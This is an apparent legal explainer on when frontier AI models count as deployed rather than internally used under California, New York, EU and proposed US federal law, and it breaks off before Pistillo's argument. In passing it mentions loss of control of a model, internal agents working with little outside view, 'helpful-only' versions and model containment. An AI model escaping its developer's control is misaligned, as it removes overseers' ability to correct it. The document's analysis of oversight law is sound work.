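# Legal tests separating internal use from deployment of frontier AI models

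## What changes in law when a model leaves the company

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous software agents. American laws define them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company that trains such a model is its developer. Developers usually use a new model inside the company well before outsiders can access it, and lawmakers in California, New York, the European Union and the US Congress have had to decide when each duty should begin.

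The legal tests distinguish internal use of a model from deployment. Internal use is use by the company that developed the model. Under California law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Many writers call internal use "internal deployment", which blurs the distinction the statutes make. The distinction is hard to apply when the user is a contractor, a sister company or a cloud host. Courts and regulators have decided very few such cases, so much of what lawyers assert about the line is argument from statutory wording.

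### From training run to release

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, code and images until it predicts that material well. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During fine-tuning, people and automated graders score the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scores well. Developers save many intermediate versions throughout both stages, and staff try these out long before a version is final. The American definitions count the computing used across all of this training, so a model can cross 10^26 operations during fine-tuning, after employees have begun to use it.

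Inside the company, engineers use the new model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor, while safety staff test it for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside testers. A limited preview for selected customers sometimes comes next, then general release. In most releases, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the weights stay on those machines. So when a model "leaves the company", usually only the set of people with access to it changes. Only an open-weight release, in which anyone may download the weights, gives other people a copy of the model.

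A model's internal stage lasts weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities for offensive cyber operations, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. That minimum runs only to the announcement, which may not be the day the public gains access, and it covers a single model. Outsiders have little view of how developers use their most capable models internally, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out, which makes a typical length hard to establish.

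New York will require summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and California's default interval is the same. A model used internally for six weeks before its public release could therefore enter internal use just after one summary and be released before the next is due. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend, as good practice, a new risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, but the American statutes do not require this.

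### The instruments and their status

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers every developer of a frontier model and places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates (companies under the same control), exceeds $500 million. The state's Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

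New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment brought the law close to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and much of the same language. But New York allows 72 hours for reporting a serious incident, while California allows 15 days, and New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. Those rules could eventually clarify the line between internal use and deployment.

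The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which include large language models, and imposes extra duties on the largest because of their "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has issued guidelines on how it interprets the Act, which do not bind the courts, and has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. The postponements in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change the starting dates for model duties.

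The fourth instrument, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is only a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it after circulating a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft appeared shortly after Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, and it lists no later action. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised that the full text would follow. The provisions described below come from the July text and may change.

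The bill will lapse unless the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, passes it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect Democrats to hold both chambers from January. They think the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but doubt that the midterm elections will end the patchwork of state laws.

The bill would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and that standard could displace the state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those fields, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly regulate. A state might argue that an existing law imposes nothing "new", but the sponsors' stated aim of preventing a patchwork of state laws weakens that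 argument. Even if the state laws were displaced, developers would still have to distinguish internal use from deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" in almost the same words as California does.

Whether the federal government can pre-empt state AI laws without an act of Congress is a separate dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, and it has contested every federal move toward doing so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). For now, developers have to plan for California's law as it stands and for New York's from January.

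### Duties by trigger

The table groups the main duties by the event that triggers them. In the state laws, "large" means above the revenue threshold. In the bill, it means gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months. "Very large" means gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the same period.

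| Trigger | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | European Union (AI Act and code) | FRONTIER bill (July text, if enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or computing power | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers: the same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will reach them | Large developers: safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
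| Internal use | Large developers: send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | Large developers: the same, every three months | Code signatories: plan for and report on risks from internal use | Large developers: summaries at least every three months, unless the government agrees to another schedule. Very large developers: outside assessments that cover internal use |
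| Deployment (in the EU, placing on the market) | Public transparency report, before or at deployment | Public transparency report, before deployment | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity | Public transparency report, before or at deployment |
| Serious incident, at any stage | Report within 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Report within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Systemic-risk models: report without undue delay | Report within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |

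The European column fits this scheme least well. The Act places its duties on a "provider". Whether a company counts as one before it supplies a model to anyone depends on the definition of placing on the market, which is essentially the first commercial supply in the Union. Notification can be due during training, which suggests that the drafters expected some obligations to apply before release. How early the other duties begin is still disputed.

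Under the American laws compared here, deployment adds duties to those that already apply to internal use. A large developer that deploys a model still has to summarise the risks of using it internally, and its framework has to cover both internal use and deployment. It also has to publish information about the particular model. According to Wiley Rein, the New York report covers the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this. Before deployment, the public may see only the company's general framework. The state receives the internal-use summaries, and New York's office has to provide a confidential channel for them.

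A large developer that can treat a stage of release as internal use can delay telling the public that the model exists, but it must still manage the model's risks.

Releasing a model changes the legal duties of smaller developers more. In both states, only large developers must produce the framework and the periodic summaries, while every frontier developer must produce the transparency report. A company below $500 million in revenue that keeps its frontier model internal therefore owes little beyond incident reports. This is realistic, because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it has anything to sell. The bill would add a spending test, but a developer would also have to exceed the revenue figure, so a laboratory with no revenue would still not count as "large" however much it spent.

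A large developer that wrongly treats a deployment as internal use will have missed its transparency report and may face penalties. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The House bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, at up to $1 million a day, so a report thirty days late could cost up to $30 million. The EU can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

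The distinction between internal use and deployment matters less for incidents, because a developer can lose control of a model or have its weights stolen before any customer has used it. New York's law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it sets a similar condition for unauthorised access to the weights. The House bill has no such condition for either event, and it would require the incident report to state whether internal use was involved. A theft of weights from a model still in internal use, with nobody hurt, would therefore be reportable under the bill but probably not under New York's law.

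The bill goes further in this direction than any enacted American law. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model had never left the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals possible. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this power as the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

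### Model M

A hypothetical case helps test the line between internal use and deployment. Model M took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. Its developer is an American company that already sells earlier models in the United States and the EU. The company earned $4 billion last year. Over the past three years, it earned $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development. These figures put it in the strictest category of every American instrument, so the answers will depend on what the company does with M, not on size.

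M passes through seven sets of hands, in this order:

1. The developer's own employees use M for coding and research.
2. A contractor, whom the developer pays but does not employ, gets an account to work on one of its projects.
3. A subsidiary with its own staff starts using M in its business.
4. A government safety institute receives access in order to test M for dangerous abilities.
5. A cloud host stores a copy of the weights and runs M on its servers.
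6. Forty customers try M in a limited preview under confidentiality terms, some of them on real work.
7. The public gains access through an app and a paid programming interface.

Research agents built on M are AI systems that plan and carry out research or engineering tasks with little human direction. They work inside the company at every stage. They write code, run experiments and help to train M's successor. Nobody outside the company gives them instructions or sees their output, but for some tasks they use other parties' websites and services on the open internet.

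## The American tests: access by a third party, use and custody

Section 22757.11(e) of California's Business and Professions Code determines when the developer of model M deploys it. Under the first sentence, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The second sentence, the development-or-evaluation exclusion, excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York and the FRONTIER bill borrow this wording, so the first court to interpret it will probably influence how lawyers read all three texts.

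The statute defines "frontier model" but not "make available", "third party", "use", "primary purpose", "developing" or "evaluating". Courts give undefined words their ordinary meaning in context. They try to read a statute so that no word is redundant, and they presume that a legislature means something different when it uses a different word. If doubt remains, they turn to the law's purpose and to legislative records such as committee analyses. The readings below apply these rules, but a court could reject any of the readings.

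### California's definition, phrase by phrase

Something is available to people who can obtain or use it. A developer that opens accounts for an outside company therefore makes M available on the day the accounts start working, even if nobody logs in for a week. The definition doesn't depend on payment, publicity or the number of recipients, so giving a single company free, confidential access is enough.

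Making a model available is also an act by the developer. A thief who copies the weights gains access that the developer never granted, and the statute treats stolen weights separately, as a possible critical safety incident. An accidental leak, such as through an internal test page that is open to the internet, is harder to classify. Two earlier texts, California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, covered access that was "foreseeably" public or available. The current definition has no such word, which gives a careless developer some support for arguing that it did not deploy the model.

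The third party must have access to the model itself, not just its output. If engineers use M to write a program and the company sells the program, the buyers have no access to M. A chatbot's customers do, because they decide what goes into the model. An intermediate case is a service in which the developer's staff run M on a client's data and send back the results. A regulator might argue that the client uses M through the staff. The developer has the better textual argument, since the client cannot operate the model, but a company could exploit that reading to sell most of M's value without ever "deploying" it.

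The recipient must also receive a frontier model. M crossed the computing threshold a third of the way through its training, so an outside partner that tried a version saved before then did not receive one. If the developer later replaced that version with newer ones, deployment could begin under the same agreement, unless the exclusion applied.

"Third party" is the least certain phrase. In a contract, a third party is anyone except the two sides that signed. Here there is only the developer, so the phrase has to mean someone other than the developer, but ordinary usage does not settle who counts as part of the developer. Employees clearly do, but it is unclear whether contractors and sister companies do.

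The rest of the statute gives limited guidance on who counts as a third party. The exclusion covers third parties who receive the model in order to develop it, and that half of the exclusion would have no effect if working on the model stopped someone from being a third party. Large developers must also describe how they use "third parties" to assess catastrophic risk, and developers often hire such assessors. A company can therefore be under contract to the developer and still be a third party. An earlier draft of the bill supports this reading. It covered assessments by "a third party that contracts with a large developer" and required the developer to disclose whether that party was independent, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

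The word "or" joins the four listed purposes, so any one is enough. "Use" is the broadest and covers ordinary access through an app or programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. A customer that fine-tunes M modifies it, and one that builds M into its own product combines it with other software, but both normally use it too. "Copying" covers cases that "use" does not, because a company can hold a copy of the weights without running them, which matters for cloud hosts.

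A developer might argue that "use" covers only use by someone who has a copy of the model. Courts sometimes read a general word in light of the words around it, and the acts listed alongside "use", copying and modifying, often require having a copy. Remote access would then not count as use. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would exempt most of the releases that the transparency report is meant to cover.

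### The development-or-evaluation exclusion

"Primary" ordinarily means main. In *Malat v. Riddell*, a 1966 tax case, the US Supreme Court read "primarily" as "of first importance" or "principally". That decision does not bind a court interpreting California's statute, but it reflects common usage. An outside tester with secondary aims, such as publishing a paper about the model, may therefore still fall within the exclusion.

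The statute does not specify whose purpose counts. Its wording ties the purpose to the act of making the model available, which the developer performs. But if the developer's stated reason settled the question, a developer could keep any early-access programme from counting as deployment by calling it an evaluation. A court would probably look for objective evidence, such as the contract terms, whether recipients pay, and what they do with the model day to day. It would also have to decide how to weigh mixed use, because the statute does not say how.

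The purpose of access can also change. Suppose a laboratory gets access to M for a month of tests and keeps its account afterwards for its own research. From then on, the developer is no longer providing access mainly for evaluation, so it has deployed M without taking any new step.

The exclusion covers work on "the frontier model", which most naturally means the model that the third party receives. An outside firm that uses M to produce training data for M's successor is developing a different model, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply. The developer could argue that the successor is only a later version of M. The statute gives this argument some support, because it counts fine-tuning of "a preceding foundation model" towards the computing total. The argument works if the developer built the successor from M's weights, but not if it trained the successor from scratch.

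Courts often read exceptions to public safety laws narrowly, which favours the state in a close case. A developer might argue that it should get the benefit of the doubt because the statute imposes penalties, but courts apply that principle mainly to criminal statutes.

It is much clearer that a developer's own use of a model is not deployment. The statute defines catastrophic risk by reference to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. If deployment already included the developer's own use, the word "use" would add nothing. The rules for safety frameworks also distinguish deciding to deploy a model from deciding to use it extensively inside the company. Employees who write code with M are therefore not deploying it, and this conclusion is about as firm as it can be under an untested statute.

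### How New York and the federal bill copy the definition

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both of California's sentences word for word. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, gives the same definition in its commentary on the enacted law. The surrounding provisions differ, as does the federal bill.

| Point | California | New York | FRONTIER bill (July text) |
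|---|---|---|---|
| Core of "deploy" | Make available to a third party for any of four purposes | Identical | The same, but only "in interstate or foreign commerce" |
| Exclusion | Primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model | Identical | Same substance, with "such model" for "the frontier model" |
| Separate words for the developer's own use | "Use" | "Use" and "operate" | "Use" and "internally utilize" |
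| Change to a model that calls for a new public report | "Substantially modified version", undefined | The same, undefined | "Substantial modification", defined by how the developer deploys the model |

In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing an ownership statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Running M for the company's own staff is operating it in any ordinary sense. A large developer whose only activity in New York is an office of engineers using M would therefore have to file, and IRMI lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. Listing the verbs separately also confirms that deploying is narrower than operating.

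Identical words may still come to mean different things in the two states. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law-firm briefing, New York's office may use its rulemaking power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", while California has given no agency a similar power. The office could therefore require more information about internal use without changing the definition of "deploy". California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Clarification of "deploy" in California will have to come from the legislature, or from a court after the Attorney General sues.

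The federal bill's phrase "in interstate or foreign commerce" reflects the limits of Congress's power, which extends to commerce between states and with other countries. A developer whose Oregon server handles requests from a customer in Texas easily meets this condition. A developer that gives a company in its own state free access to a model running on local machines might not, because the Supreme Court has read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". Few releases are this local, but one that was might count as deployment under California's law and not under the bill.

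The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. A developer that sold remote access to a model for a year and then published the weights would therefore have substantially modified the model, even though the weights were the same. California and New York leave developers to specify in their own frameworks when a modified model needs a new report.

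Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include provisions on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A duty to contain a model would make most sense before deployment, when the model is supposed to stay inside the company.

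### The use test

A law can directly regulate how a developer uses its own model. California tried this with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, which did not define "deploy", attached duties to two acts: using a model for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance, and making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

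Before either act, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also prohibited either act if it carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. A company that found M too dangerous to sell could not have kept using it to write product code, though it could have continued to train and test M under other duties that began before training.

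"Exclusively" is much stricter than "primary", the word in the current law. Suppose engineers test M by giving it real work on the company's payment system, and then keep the code it writes. Testing may be their main aim, but it is hard to call it their only one, so SB 1047 would probably have applied. But the bill was narrower than the current law in another respect. It might not have covered an outside research group with private, unpaid access for its own experiments, because the group is neither a commercial nor a public user and the developer is not using the model itself. Under the definition California later adopted, that access is deployment.

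In the June 2025 text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), "deploy" meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. The definition excepted training or developing the model, evaluating it "or other frontier models", and complying with federal or state law. Any other use by the developer's own employees therefore counted as deployment.

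The exceptions would have drawn odd distinctions between research uses. Employees who had M grade its successor's answers would have been evaluating another frontier model, which was not deployment. If they had M write training data for the successor, they would have been developing another frontier model, and the text had no exception for that. An engineer could do both in an afternoon, and a regulator would have to rely on the company's records to tell them apart.

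Before deploying a model, a large developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of deployment included the developer's own use, so these rules applied to internal use too. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

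According to Cooley, Hochul signed this text on the understanding that legislators would amend it. It was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, but the amended version replaced it in the month that period ended, so New York's use test was in force for a few weeks at most.

The replacement dropped the words "to use a frontier model" from the definition. Courts normally infer that a legislature that deletes words from a statute meant to change the law, so this deletion is the best evidence that a developer's own use is not deployment in New York. The same amendment created separate duties for internal use, which suggests that the drafters chose to address it separately, rather than giving it little thought while matching California's law.

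### Why California chose access by a third party

The legislative record contains little explanation of the choice. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the third-party wording and the exclusion were already in the text of 8 July 2025, at that stage for all "foundation models". The committee set out the definition without giving a reason for it. Its members knew of the alternative, since the same analysis mentions that SB 1047 would have prohibited "releasing or using" models that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee presented SB 53 as a narrower bill with a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

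The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It lists the changes that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns, including one about internal use. The July text had required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites. By September, they only had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This recorded concession limited who could read the information, and the third-party definition predated it.

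Both analyses describe the transparency report as one for "each released model". A developer could cite that phrase to argue that a confidential preview is not deployment because it is not a release. But the statute's wording is broader, and courts follow the text of a statute over a staff summary of it.

Ease of proof may have been a reason to define "deploy" by access. The July text directed the Attorney General, when updating the definition of "large developer", to aim for definitions that people outside the company could verify. An access test has this advantage, since an outside user has an account or a contract and can testify about it. The committee did not make that argument for "deploy", so this is a guess. Kwon and Casper (2026) offer another explanation in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They think that frontier AI laws inherited the assumptions of product regulation,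 in which a company finishes developing a product before selling it and the danger comes from customers' use. Those assumptions fit poorly when a developer uses an unreleased model on its own systems.

### The custody test

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, takes a third approach. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill, a developer deploys such a system when it acts to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" the system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes publishing an open-source system.

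The bill does not define "custody", which ordinarily means possession or control, and "outside the custody of the developer" has two possible meanings. It may describe where the system is, in which case a developer deploys M only by letting a copy leave its custody, and giving customers access through its own servers is not deployment. Or it may describe where the access takes place, in which case giving any outside user access is deployment.

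Word order favours the first meaning, because the phrase directly follows "system", but the second fits the rest of the bill better. "Otherwise provide access" would add little to "release" and "sell" if it covered only handing over a copy. A ban on deploying untested systems would also achieve little if it left out remote access, which is how developers usually sell frontier models.

The bill has no exclusion for development or evaluation. If remote access counts, a developer that lets a private laboratory test M has deployed it. The consequences are limited, because the bill bans deployment only for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The ban also applies only to developers that are not taking part in the federal programme, so a participating developer could send M to any number of testers.

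Parts of the bill also apply without deployment. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of a system intended for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It must then join the programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that fails to participate also faces the fine of at least $1 million a day. Kwon and Casper describe the bill as enforceable only when a developer releases a system externally, but that is true only of the ban on deployment. Their stronger criticism is that officials would need to know which companies to ask, and a purely internal system gives them no outward sign that it exists.

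The table applies each test to M. "Yes" means the activity would be deployment or, under SB 1047, one of the two regulated acts. The answers follow the most natural reading of each text and assume that M's successor is a separate model.

| Activity | Third-party test (California, New York, FRONTIER bill) | Use test (SB 1047) | Use test (RAISE Act, June 2025) | Custody test (Hawley–Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
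| Employees write product code with M | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employees use M to produce training data for its successor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employees use M to grade its successor's answers | No | Yes | No | No |
| An outside laboratory tests M remotely and does nothing else with it | No | No | No | Yes, if remote access counts |
| A customer pays for remote access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if remote access counts |
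| Anyone may download the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests differ most when employees use M for their work, which the third-party test never counts as deployment. Employees may also use a different version from the one customers receive. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and that internal systems can have powers that no customer gets, such as starting training runs. If M's developer sold a restricted version and kept a helpful-only one for its staff, its transparency report would have to cover only the version it sold. The helpful-only version might appear only in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk.

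## The European test: placing on the market and putting into service

The EU's AI Act draws on European product-safety law, where most duties begin when a manufacturer first supplies a product to the market. It has no counterpart to California's "deploy". In the Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system professionally and under their own authority, such as an accountancy firm that buys a chatbot. The developer of model M may also be a deployer when its own staff use M, which is nearly the reverse of the American usage.

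The Act also distinguishes models from systems. M is a model, which is a set of weights. An AI system is something people can operate, typically a model joined to an interface, instructions and tools such as a code editor. A chatbot built on M is a system. The Act expressly covers a company's own use of its systems, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a company's own use of its models.

### The definitions

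Four definitions matter here, all of them in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of that part of the Act:

- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) means supplying a model or system commercially, even at no charge, "for distribution or use on the Union market".
- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) means making the system or model available there for the first time.
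- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system so that its intended use can begin, either by a deployer or "for own use in the Union".
- A provider (Article 3(3)) is whoever develops a model or system, or commissions one, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. With a system, putting it into service under that name is enough.

A company can therefore place a model on the market, but under these definitions it can put only a system into service. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, likewise covers providers of systems if they place them on the market or put them into service, but providers of models only if they place them on the market. Article 2(1) also covers deployers based in the Union and foreign companies whose output is used there, but again only for systems. The distinction is unlikely to be a mistake, because the drafters kept it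 in both the definitions and the scope article.

Most of the Act's rules for AI systems concern particular uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so few of them apply to an in-house coding assistant. The provider of a powerful model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. If internal use does not place M on the market, that use does not trigger the provider's duties, even though the Act covers the assistant that M powers.

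The wording above predates the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It made what the legislators called "targeted amendments" to the AI Act, including a rewritten definition of "safety component". Anyone relying on the exact words of Articles 2 and 3 should check the consolidated text.

### Own use in product law

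The Blue Guide, a 2022 Commission notice on EU product laws in general, says that making a product available requires an offer or agreement between two or more persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. The agreement can be oral, and no physical handover is needed. A manufacturer that builds a machine for its own factory normally does not place it on the market. Some product laws also cover goods made for the maker's own use, and the AI Act does so for AI systems.

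If this rule governs models, a developer whose own engineers are M's only users has not placed M on the market, because it has made no offer to anyone. (Whether employees or a subsidiary could be the second person is a separate question.)

The words "for own use" in Article 3(11) support the developer's position more than the Commission's. The Commission could reply that a company using its own system supplies it "for own use" under that article, so perhaps a company can also supply a model to itself under Article 3(10). But the drafters added "for own use" where they wanted to cover self-supply and left it out of the definition that applies to models. If every supply included supply to oneself, they would not have needed to add those words.

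The Blue Guide is an imperfect authority here because it was written for goods. A customer who sends requests to M over the internet acquires no ownership or possession of M, yet the Act's preamble lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. The guide's condition about transferring rights therefore cannot apply literally to models. This objection does not undermine the idea that a market needs two parties.

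### Recital 97, step by step

The preamble to an EU law consists of numbered recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons. Recital 97 contains most of what they wrote about internal use of models. Its relevant sentences run in this order:

1. Providers' duties apply "once" they have placed a model on the market, a word that stands in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*.
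2. If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. The duties for models do not apply to an own model used for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
4. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows.
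5. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used before market placement for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping.

The integration rule in step 2 prevents a company that sells a chatbot, but never offers the underlying model separately, from claiming to have supplied only a system. But the rule also applies when the provider puts the system into service, which the Act defines to include own use. If M's developer gives staff in its Dublin office an assistant built on M, then on the recital's wording the developer has placed M on the market without selling anything.

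The exemption in step 3 covers some internal uses, but only if they meet all its conditions. If the Dublin staff use the assistant to summarise meetings, that use probably meets them all. If recruiters use it to rank job applicants, the exemption does not apply, because the process affects the applicants' rights even though it is internal. The exemption also would not apply to software that scores employees' performance, because the scoring affects the employees' rights.

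"Essential" is harder to apply, and the Act does not define it. Suppose M reviews every change to the code of the company's paid service. If human reviewers could take over within a week, M is useful but arguably not essential. If the company has since dismissed those reviewers and planned its releases around M's speed, M may have become essential, although neither M nor its task has changed. A developer would have to reassess whether a model is essential as its staff came to rely on it.

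The exemption also suggests that internal use can sometimes place a model on the market, since legislators would otherwise have had little reason to exempt only some internal processes. A developer could answer that the exemption begins with "in any case", a phrase lawyers sometimes use to reassure readers rather than to change a result. That reading is possible, but the exemption's conditions are too specific to be there only for reassurance.

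M is well above the EU's computing threshold, so the sentence about systemic risk may remove the exemption altogether. That sentence comes directly after the exemption, and "always" most naturally means that the exemption is unavailable to such models. The developer could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that arise after market placement, but this reading would make "always" almost redundant. The sentence does not itself make internal use a form of market placement, so the Commission would still have to establish that on other grounds.

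A recital cannot override an article. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. Under these decisions, the Commission cannot enforce the integration rule unless the articles can be read to allow it, and a developer cannot rely on the exemption if the articles clearly cover its conduct.

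The dispute therefore depends on whether making a model available on the market, as Article 3(10) defines it, can include a company's use of its own model in running its business. If the definition requires a second party, the recital contradicts the article on own use, and the article prevails. If the definition can include own use, the recital is a legitimate guide to its meaning.

### The Commission's examples

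The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list nine examples of placing a model on the market. A provider does so when, for the first time, it:

- offers the model in the Union through a software library or package;
- offers it through a programming interface;
- uploads it to a public repository for download;
- supplies it as a physical copy;
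- offers it through a cloud computing service;
- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- builds it into a chatbot that people reach through a website;
- builds it into a mobile application sold or given away in app stores;
- uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

Only the internal-process example lacks an outside recipient. The recital exempts a model if the process is not essential and does not affect rights. The Commission derived its example by inverting this exemption, so it treats a model as placed on the market if the process is essential or affects rights.

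That step is open to challenge because a provider can fail to qualify for an exemption without having done what creates the duty. The Commission also asks readers to interpret its examples in line with the Blue Guide, but does not explain how the internal-process example fits the guide's general rule on own use.

The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still carry considerable weight in practice, because the Commission alone enforces the duties for models and has said it will base its enforcement on this interpretation. The Commission repeats in a separate FAQ that a model used for such internal processes is on the market.

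Published guidelines also limit what the issuing authority can do. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own guidelines on fines without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. By analogy, a developer has a good argument against a fine if its internal use clearly falls outside the ninth example, but if the use falls inside it, the developer would probably have to persuade a court that the Commission has misread the Act.

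The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025 and promised to update them as technology and markets change. In May 2026, the guidelines' download page still showed that publication date and no revision. That month, lawyers were citing a final version that has a later document number and also contains the internal-process example.

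Enforcement of the Act has begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a press report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. An incident with an unreleased model could force the Commission to decide whether the Act's model duties applied to the model.

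### Pistillo's argument for covering internal use

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) makes the fullest case for covering internal use. He considers the matter open, and his argument has three steps.

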